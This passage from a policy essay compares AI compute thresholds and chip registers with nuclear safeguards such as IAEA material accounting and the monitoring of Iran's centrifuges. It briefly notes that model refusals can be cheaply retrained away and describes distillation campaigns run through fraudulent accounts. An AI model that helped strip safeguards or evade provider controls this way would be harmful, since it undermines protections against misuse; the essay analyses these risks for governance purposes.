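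California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning. Developers must publish certain facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million for a violation.

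Earlier American attempts to set a compute threshold did not last. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces the first working threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

Pistillo and colleagues support compute thresholds for practical reasons. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, outsiders can check it afterwards, and the very high cost of large runs keeps universities and small firms out of scope. They treat the threshold as a filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely, and don't claim that a model above it is dangerous or that one below it is safe. They also want the law to include a way of updating the threshold.

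This makes a compute threshold different in kind from a significant quantity. The 25 kg is an amount of the dangerous material itself, while 10²⁵ FLOP is an amount of work. The nuclear counterpart would be a rule that applied to any plant once it had done 5,400 SWU. That rule would be reasonable because the formula relates the work to the product. Nothing comparable relates FLOP to what a model can do, although *scaling laws* come closest.

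### What a quantity of training compute predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's errors shrink as its developer makes it bigger or trains it on more data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and measured the *loss* of each, meaning how badly it predicted the next piece of text. Their results fitted this formula:

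L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and B are constants.

Training compute follows from the same two quantities. For each token, the software multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per weight per token, or

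C = 6 × N × D

A developer who uses ten times as much compute can therefore raise N and D by a factor of about 3.2 each. Under Hoffmann's formula, this removes about 30 percent of the avoidable error. The loss falls smoothly as C grows, with no sudden drop at any value of C.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the estimate works. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N is 37 billion. DeepSeek states in its technical report that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

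An auditor could check this against the hardware. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is a believable rate, roughly a third of what this type of chip can do at 16-bit precision. Here compute oversight does resemble inspecting a centrifuge plant, where the number and type of machines limit how much work the plant can have done.

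### Most of the work comes early

Enrichment and training are most alike in how the work is distributed. Most of the separative work needed to make bomb-grade uranium is done by the time the uranium is reactor fuel, and most of the training compute has usually gone into *pretraining*, the long first run on general text. The developer then makes the model much more capable with smaller rounds of training.

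DeepSeek used 119,000 chip-hours to teach V3 to handle longer texts and only 5,000 for the final refinement. It later used the pretrained model to build R1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this took another 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3 had taken. R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming.

Boyer and colleagues conclude that a secret enrichment plant can be much smaller, and is easier to hide, if it starts from low-enriched rather than natural uranium. Inspectors therefore track reactor fuel as well as bomb material. The AI equivalent would be to track capable pretrained models, which current law does only in part. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the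 original training compute. A refinement on the scale of R1 would fall well below that threshold.

The match has since become looser. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run the later, trial-and-error stage of training at the scale of pretraining. Uranium enrichers have no such choice, because the formula fixes how much work remains after 5 percent. If other developers follow xAI, the last stage of training will use enough compute for regulators to notice it separately.

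### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of the same quality with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They based this estimate on models published between 2012 and 2023.

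Three years contain four and a half periods of eight months, and 2 to the power 4.5 is about 23. So if a certain ability took 10²⁵ FLOP when legislators set the threshold, a developer could reach it three years later with about 4 × 10²³. The uncertainty is large:

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall over three years | Compute for an ability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
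| 8 months | 23-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5 months | 147-fold | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |

DeepSeek-V3 fits the middle row well. It came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored at least as high on most standard tests, with about a sixth of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4. If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls to almost exactly a sixth in 21 months. But this is only one comparison between two rough estimates, and part of V3's quality came from *distillation*, since DeepSeek refined it on text that an R1 model had produced.

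Progress for small models has been much slower than the average suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and could explain only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with scale. The 23-fold figure is therefore better read as an estimate for large training runs, and would be too high for someone training a small model on modest hardware.

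The price of AI is falling much faster than the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, and people often confuse the two. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which would be about 2,200-fold over three years. Applying that figure to a training threshold would overstate the drift about a hundredfold.

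Epoch's figure measures the price of *running* a model that achieves the score. That price also falls when chips get cheaper, when companies cut their margins and when smaller models replace larger ones. Chip prices alone fall 30 percent a year for the same computing power, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay. In another paper, *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that prices for a given benchmark score were falling 5- to 10-fold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about 3-fold. Ho and colleagues found training compute falling at a similar rate, but the 3-fold figure is for the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train one.

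Training thresholds also leave out the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model from 2024, solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition with one attempt at each. It solved 93 percent when OpenAI had it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a scoring program to pick the best. The model's training compute was the same in both cases. With uranium, spending more on using a cylinder of reactor fuel does not turn it into bomb material.

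The largest developers have kept using more compute, which causes the opposite problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. A threshold meant to pick out a few exceptional models would then cover many ordinary ones. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who also wanted it revised.

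These two kinds of drift call for opposite corrections. The threshold has to come down as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but it has to go up if the aim is to catch only the most advanced models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but doesn't specify which aim takes priority. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any change, and the July text still had the original number.

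### Is the uranium figure any firmer?

The significant quantity is less settled than people who contrast it with AI tend to assume. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that writers often wrongly call it the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about who might be building the weapon, and its figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

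The IAEA has practical reasons to resist lowering the figure. Moore explains that inspectors must visit often enough to stop anyone diverting a significant quantity between visits. Halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the agency is always short of money. The figure therefore depends partly on how much inspection governments are willing to pay for.

Inspectors cannot always measure to this standard. In a very large enrichment plant, small errors in weighing and sampling add up. Boyer and colleagues calculated that for a plant with a capacity of 9 million SWU a year, an error of 0.2 percent leaves about 220 kg of uranium-235 uncertain each year, almost three significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA sets its alarm at three times the uncertainty to avoid false accusations, so if nearly nine significant quantities went missing, the alarm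 would have only an even chance of going off. Boyer and colleagues conclude that seals, cameras and continuous process monitoring must make up for the limits of material accounting.

The 25 kg figure is therefore a convention, and possibly a poor one, but its error stays the same, unlike a compute threshold's. If the critics are right that it is eight times too high, it has probably been about that far off since 1980, and the IAEA could fix it with one correction. At the eight-month rate, a compute threshold becomes eight times too high in two years, and regulators would have to correct it every few years for as long as algorithms improve.

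The claim that AI has no threshold of danger also needs qualifying. In their AI Frontiers commentary, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn compare AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns and electricity, which became more useful as they improved, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave whoever built it first a permanent lead, but they consider the idea too vague and unproven to base policy on.

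This is a fair description of AI's value to a country in general, but particular dangers may be less gradual. An unskilled criminal may get little use from a model that can complete nine of the ten steps in breaking into a computer network, but great use from one that can complete all ten. Smooth scaling laws don't rule this out, because they describe average error over huge amounts of text, and success at a long task can depend on getting every step right. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe performance as rising with compute "with occasional surprising leaps".

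Governments already act on abilities of this kind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026 because it feared people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban once the company had promised more safeguards. The government was concerned about what the model could do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

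A threshold of ability would be closer to the significant quantity than any number of FLOP, because it would be defined by what makes a model dangerous. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then someone may already have misused or stolen it. The European law tries to combine both kinds of threshold. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its tested capabilities, or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model is under 10²⁵ FLOP. This seems to me the right use of a compute figure, because regulators can use it to choose which models to test first and then decide what to do next based on the results.

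*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, which would avoid most of the problem. California's revenue test partly does this. A company's size doesn't change with each new training method, though the rule would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

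### Fuel, weapons and models that do both

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that they can measure a sample of uranium to learn whether it is reactor fuel or close to weapons grade. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider this separation between civil and military programmes the main reason nuclear controls are workable. The United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries to support nuclear energy while preventing the spread of weapons. Partner countries receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

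Klyman and Piliero find nothing similar in AI. A system that helps chemists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and one that writes a company's mass emails could as easily write disinformation. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they note that anyone able to retrain a model can remove these refusals cheaply. Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into agreements about conduct, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres and warn each other about them. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs.

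The line between peaceful and military nuclear activity is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They describe bomb-grade enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel as having no peaceful purpose, but some research reactors have run on highly enriched uranium, and France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel. The IAEA's rules also let a state withdraw material from safeguards for submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the agency. By the calculation above, a country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

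The 20 percent line is also in dispute. Many designs for small reactors need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, which legally counts as low-enriched. A 2024 article in *Science* argued that material above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, according to a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, challenged the article in an open letter. In January 2025 the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons said it was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

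Even so, both sides are arguing about a quantity that inspectors can measure. If governments set the line at 12 percent, the IAEA would know how to apply it. But no measurement of a model's weights would show whether the model is civil or military, because the same weights serve both purposes and the use depends on what the user asks for.

In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has a far larger civilian side than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict controls on nuclear technology affect a fairly small industry, whereas companies in almost every sector want to use AI. They conclude that governments should regulate AI through the bodies that already oversee medicines, aviation or telecommunications, and that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" wastes time.

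Some critics of chip controls go further. They argue that uranium in large amounts has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is useful for almost everything, but governments can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips are themselves useful for almost everything, and these critics say nobody has found a technical way to identify the dangerous computations while keeping the rest private. They conclude that strict control would intrude on all users of the chips and give alarming power to whoever ran it.

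Astral Codex Ten answers a version of this complaint in an essay defending Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Under the plan, chip factories, their large customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. The essay compares this to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which barely raise prices and greatly annoy doctors and patients, but have not produced a police state. Its author guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. The essay concedes that Plan A's ban on companies training new open-weight models after 2030 is a more serious drawback.

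Others reply that phones and games consoles already run only manufacturer-approved software. This answer is weaker because no law requires the restriction, and anyone who dislikes it can buy an ordinary computer.

I think the critics are right about use and mostly wrong about training. A rule for training runs needs to cover only the places that can carry them out, and these currently belong to a few very large companies. But to stop a poisoner from getting help from a model that also serves chemists, someone has to look at what people ask it, whereas nuclear inspectors never had to watch a power station's customers. AI companies already monitor use to some extent. Astral Codex Ten describes how about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, months before that user killed eight people in Canada.

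The answer on training also depends on how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The comparison with medicine factories works as long as only a few companies own enough chips to train one. If the compute needed falls 23-fold in three years, a rule written for those companies must either cover runs 23 times smaller, which would subject many more people to inspection, or miss some models with the ability it was meant to control.

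## Iran's unverified uranium and the record a training run leaves

Rules for future enrichment or training do not cover the uranium and models that already exist. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the plants that had enriched Iran's uranium, and seventeen months later the IAEA still could not say where the most dangerous part of it was. A trained model also outlasts its training run, but an auditor has much less to measure.

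### What inspectors knew, and what they lost

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attacks began. Most of it was enriched to reactor-fuel level or lower, but 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 percent. Iran is the only state to have made such material after promising under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg, and they estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records.

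Enriched to 60 percent, this uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities. As solid uranium hexafluoride it would weigh about 650 kg and take up about 130 litres, less than a full bathtub. The operator has to divide it among many small containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few vehicles could still carry all of it.

Iran's three working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, held more than 20,000 centrifuges in 125 cascades. The IAEA concluded from satellite images that the attacks had destroyed the above-ground part of the Natanz pilot plant, extensively damaged the underground halls there, and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000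 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

On the first day of the bombing, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". The agency replied that Iran would have to declare any transfer of nuclear material. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with it. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board asked for regular reports on the stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

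Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, and that Iran had still not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA normally aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of this material within a month. It has lost *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors trust an earlier result without measuring everything again.

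The agency has some idea where the uranium is. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that a significant amount of the 60 percent material was in the tunnels at Isfahan, Murphy reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) lists Fordow and two tunnel sites at or near Natanz as other possible locations. Grossi has also said that inspectors sealed about 440 kg on their last visit and now need to check that the seals are still in place, according to UN News (2026).

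Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also worries about leaks from the agency and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). The United States and its European allies call this stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspections.

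The dispute weakens one argument for AI treaties. Baker expected governments to worry about disclosing the locations of their data centres, but judged this manageable because nearly all states had agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites. Since then, Israel and the United States have bombed sites that Iran had declared. The declarations did not expose Natanz and Fordow, which foreign intelligence services already knew about, but that might not reassure a government deciding whether to list its data centres.

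### Stockpiles and spent work

The bombing did not undo the enrichment, so whoever recovers the uranium won't have to repeat it. The standard formula gives about 125 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of 60 percent uranium if the plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the waste. The 440.9 kg would therefore have taken about 55,000 SWU and 64 tonnes of natural uranium to make.

In both uranium enrichment and AI, the machines and their products (enriched uranium or model weights) last, but the work the machines do cannot be stored. A centrifuge that stands idle for a year cannot do twice as much separative work the next year, and a chip cannot make up for idle time either. People sometimes say that a country can stockpile uranium but can only use compute, which compares the product of enrichment with the work that goes into AI.

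Disabling chips after a training run therefore affects the finished model no more than bombing Natanz affected the uranium already made there. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 670 gigabytes, so the owner can copy them to a portable drive before an attack. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to run the model.

Chips matter more to a finished model than centrifuges do to finished bomb material, because nobody can use the model without chips. A government that removed most of an opponent's chips would sharply limit how many copies the opponent could run at once, but it would have to find almost all the chips to stop the opponent from running any copies.

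### Why the books balance for uranium

Material accountancy works because enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium. It only sorts the isotopes. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium containing 0.711 percent uranium-235, and turns it into 87.4 kg of product at 5 percent and 912.6 kg of waste at 0.3 percent. Two sums must then come out right, in kilograms:

Total uranium: 1,000 = 87.4 + 912.6

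Uranium-235: 7.11 = 4.37 + 2.74

The inspector starts with the stock measured at the last check, adds what has arrived since, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with the stock measured now. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*. Some difference is normal, because no scale is perfect and a little uranium sticks to the pipes.

If someone removes 10 kg of the product, the first sum comes out 10 kg short. If they replace it with 10 kg of natural uranium, the first sum balances, but the second comes out 0.43 kg short because natural uranium contains much less uranium-235. Inspectors therefore take samples as well as weighing the cylinders.

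The waste is also a record of the enrichment, even if the operator hides all 87.4 kg of product and destroys the plant's logbooks. The 912.6 kg of waste contained 6.49 kg of uranium-235 when it was natural uranium and now contains 2.74 kg. The missing 3.75 kg went into the product, and an inspector can work out roughly how much product it would make. IAEA inspectors did a far more complicated version of this in South Africa in the early 1990s, when they used the enrichment plant's operating records and a uranium-235 balance to check how much bomb material the country had made.

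Accountancy has limits even here. If inspectors return to Isfahan and find 350 kg, they will know that about 90 kg is missing, but they may not be able to tell whether it is under rubble or Iran moved it.

### Why they don't balance for AI

A training run uses electricity, data and chip time, but no conservation law connects these inputs to the model that comes out. The electricity turns into heat whatever the chips compute, and the data is still there afterwards. The size of the model file depends on its number of weights, not on how long the developer trained it, so DeepSeek-V3 took up as much space on the first day of training as on the last.

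The nearest equivalent is a balance of chip time. A company with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to use in a 30-day month. At a typical working speed, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one training run just above the European threshold, three runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, or processing about 140 trillion tokens for customers with a model like V3. An auditor can check that the reported hours add up to 7.2 million, but they still will if the company reports a secret training run as customer service. There is no second sum, like the one for uranium-235, to reveal the false entry. Technical checks on what chips are computing, which some AI treaty proposals include, could fill this gap.

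Training compute depends on the number of weights and the number of training tokens, and an auditor can determine only the first from the weights file. The auditor could also test the model and use a scaling law to estimate how much compute its performance required. But a better training method, or distillation from another model, gives the same performance with less compute, so the auditor could not tell an efficient run from one that the developer had under-reported.

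An auditor reconstructing past training would mostly need records: the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips, intermediate versions of the weights, electricity bills and invoices for rented machines. The developer controls the most informative records and could edit or delete them. An electricity company's meter readings are harder to fake, but they show only that the chips were busy.

### What a count of chips can establish

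A count of chips says much more about future training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so assume that they reach 40 percent of this. Then 100,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

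The same run takes about eight years with 1,000 chips. The last column of this table applies the eight-month halving time for training compute from the previous section. At that rate, the same ability would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 13 days |
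| 1,000 | 8 years | 4 months |
| 16 | 495 years | 22 years |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s is no longer exceptional. Colossus 1, which had that much computing power, was the largest data centre in the world in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. By June 2025 the largest had three times as much.

An inspector who knows that a country has only 1,000 such chips can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for years, whatever the country intends. But the last column shows that this assurance weakens as methods improve.

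If a register existed at the time, it would also show the maximum amount of training a company could have done. A company that had 100,000 H100s for a year could have completed at most about twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the register would not show how many it completed, if any.

The assurance is also weaker if the country already has a capable pretrained model. On 1,000 chips, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have taken 111 days, but turning the resulting model into R1 would have taken six days.

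### Counting centrifuges under the Iran agreement

Monitoring centrifuges is therefore a better model for overseeing chips than weighing uranium, which is a poor one. Iran agreed to centrifuge monitoring in 2015 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with six other governments and the European Union.

The agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years, and required it to put surplus machines into IAEA-monitored storage. An IR-1 does at most about 1 SWU a year. American officials wanted at least a year's warning, and at that rate 5,060 machines would need nearly 13 months to do the 5,360 SWU for one significant quantity, starting from natural uranium. The low-enriched uranium that Iran could keep would have shortened this time, and the machines' poor performance in practice would have lengthened it.

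A state could evade a limit on installed centrifuges by building more in secret, so the agreement also covered manufacturing. Inspectors continuously monitored the equipment Iran used to make rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. Because they knew how many centrifuges existed at the start and watched production of the parts, they could keep a running total of the centrifuges in the whole country. The IAEA put the cost of all its work under the agreement and Iran's Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year.

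The total remained reliable for about five years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing inspectors into the workshops, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The agency says it will not be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran made after that.

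The agency says Iran must urgently let it account for the missing uranium. If inspectors get back in, they can weigh what they find and compare it with the expected 440.9 kg. They have no such figure for centrifuges. They counted the machines in the declared plants until June 2025, but they cannot calculate how many others should exist.

The destruction of more than 20,000 centrifuges is only partly reassuring, because a small number of hidden machines could enrich Iran's 60 percent stock to 90 percent within months. Enriching the whole stock, while leaving 20 percent uranium-235 in the waste, would take only about 560 SWU and yield nine significant quantities. Before the war, Fordow had cascades of up to 174 IR-6 centrifuges, newer machines that each do roughly 5 SWU a year. One such cascade could produce the first significant quantity in about a month and all nine in about eight months,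 not counting setup time.

Chip oversight would face the same problem if it began late or lapsed. A register that starts at the factory can track every chip made from then on, but inspectors would have to find older chips one by one. After a gap of a year and a half, as in Iran, a government could show returning inspectors every chip on the old list, and they still would not know what it had bought, built or trained in the meantime.

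Cost is a smaller worry. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting large-scale AI training would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards. The estimate assumes that rules cover only data centres and that people can't get around them by using ordinary consumer chips.

### The chips already in use

Analysts compare chips of different designs by the number of H100s that would match their computing power. Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating. The world's stock tripled that year. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four and a half hours.

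Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that these figures are estimates based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. A register would have to be much more exact, closer to an inspector's inventory, because missing 1 percent of the operating stock would leave out the equivalent of 160,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 18 days.

Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI computing power by auditing five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Those audits would leave out the other 29 percent, which is equivalent to more than four million H100s.

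The stock of AI chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of data and analysis updated in November 2026, gives a 2.6-fold increase in total computing capacity in a year. If this continued, chips in use before a register began would make up 38 percent of the world's capacity after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three, even if none wore out. A country relying on unregistered old chips would fall further behind the leading developers each year.

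Analysts disagree about how long those chips would stay useful. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years because better chips keep appearing. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that they last significantly longer. This matters to investors because a company that spreads the cost of its chips over more years reports higher profits. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, estimated that large technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro considered such fears overstated.

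Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* bases its argument mostly on profit. It treats a chip's useful life as over when electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A government running a secret programme would not apply that test and could run old chips at a loss until they broke.

Rapid growth in the world's stock of chips therefore helps a register that starts late only if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models. If the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, the old chips remain a problem for as long as they work, and better training methods make each of them more useful.

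## How trained models spread once they exist

A register of chips can limit how many models a country trains, but it doesn't stop existing models from spreading. Developers publish model weights, rivals train their own models on a finished model's answers, and outsiders sometimes obtain weights that the developer meant to keep private.

### A file and a cylinder of uranium

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre. The owner still has the original, and whoever received the copy can make more.

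A country that hands over 25 kg of highly enriched uranium has 25 kg less, and the recipient cannot make more from it. Governments can also remove uranium from a country. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan with its government's agreement. Both governments could weigh the material, and Kazakhstan no longer had it. Governments cannot remove a published model this way, because nobody can show that they have collected every copy.

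### Weights that anyone can download

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks a volunteer programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Training the largest version had taken Meta about a million chip-hours, but its file was about 130 gigabytes, which a good home connection could download in a few hours. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

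DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone use, change and resell it. It also published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Within a month Perplexity, an American search company, had retrained R1 to answer questions that Chinese censorship forbids and had published the result, which DeepSeek could not have prevented.

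Open-weight models have since become much larger. According to the investor Tunguz, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Z.ai, also Chinese, publishes many of its GLM models, and OpenAI and Google have released smaller open models. Users can adapt an open model and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out, but they can also remove its guardrails. Compute thresholds miss many of these models. Epoch AI's available estimates of training compute for the main open models of late 2025 and early 2026 are usually 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the European threshold.

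### Weapon designs and model weights

Sastry and colleagues see published weights as a serious gap in the nuclear analogy. They argue that someone with only moderate machine-learning skills can download the weights and use the model without training it, whereas weapon designs have seldom been enough to build a bomb. Publishing weights, in their view, therefore undermines chip controls in a way that publishing nuclear science does not undermine nuclear controls.

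The nuclear half of this argument has good support. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from published sources. The laboratory's experts found the design credible, but the physicists had no fissile material to build it with. Libya bought weapon drawings from the Khan network and gave them up in 2004, never having got an enrichment plant to work.

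But a weapon design is a set of instructions, while a model's weights are a finished product. The AI counterpart of a weapon design is a description of how to train a model. DeepSeek's technical reports describe its methods in some detail, but a reader would need a couple of thousand chips to repeat the work. The weights correspond more closely to enriched uranium, since the expensive work has already gone into them. The nuclear experience is a fair guide to what happens when researchers publish methods, but it offers no reassurance about weights, because no government has had to deal with bomb material that people could download.

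Practical know-how is a much smaller obstacle to using an open model than it was for the Khan network's customers, who found it hard to acquire. Hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together run open models on their own machines and sell access, so a customer doesn't need to know how to set one up. Improving a model is harder. Perplexity could retrain R1 because it had suitable data, staff and chips. A small group that wanted a model to excel at a specialised task would need all of these too, although it would still skip the most expensive stage of building one.

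Published weights also become outdated. The LLaMA files from 2023 still work, but they are far weaker than models anyone can now download for free. This reduces some dangers but not others. An old model becomes less useful to hackers as defenders get better ones. But a model that can guide someone through making a poison can still do so when newer models exist, just as a bomb made from uranium enriched in 1960 would still explode.

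### Learning from a model's answers

A company that keeps its weights secret still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make small, cheap models from their own large ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's model against its terms of use.

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of such accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those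 of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The numbers then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages here are simple divisions:

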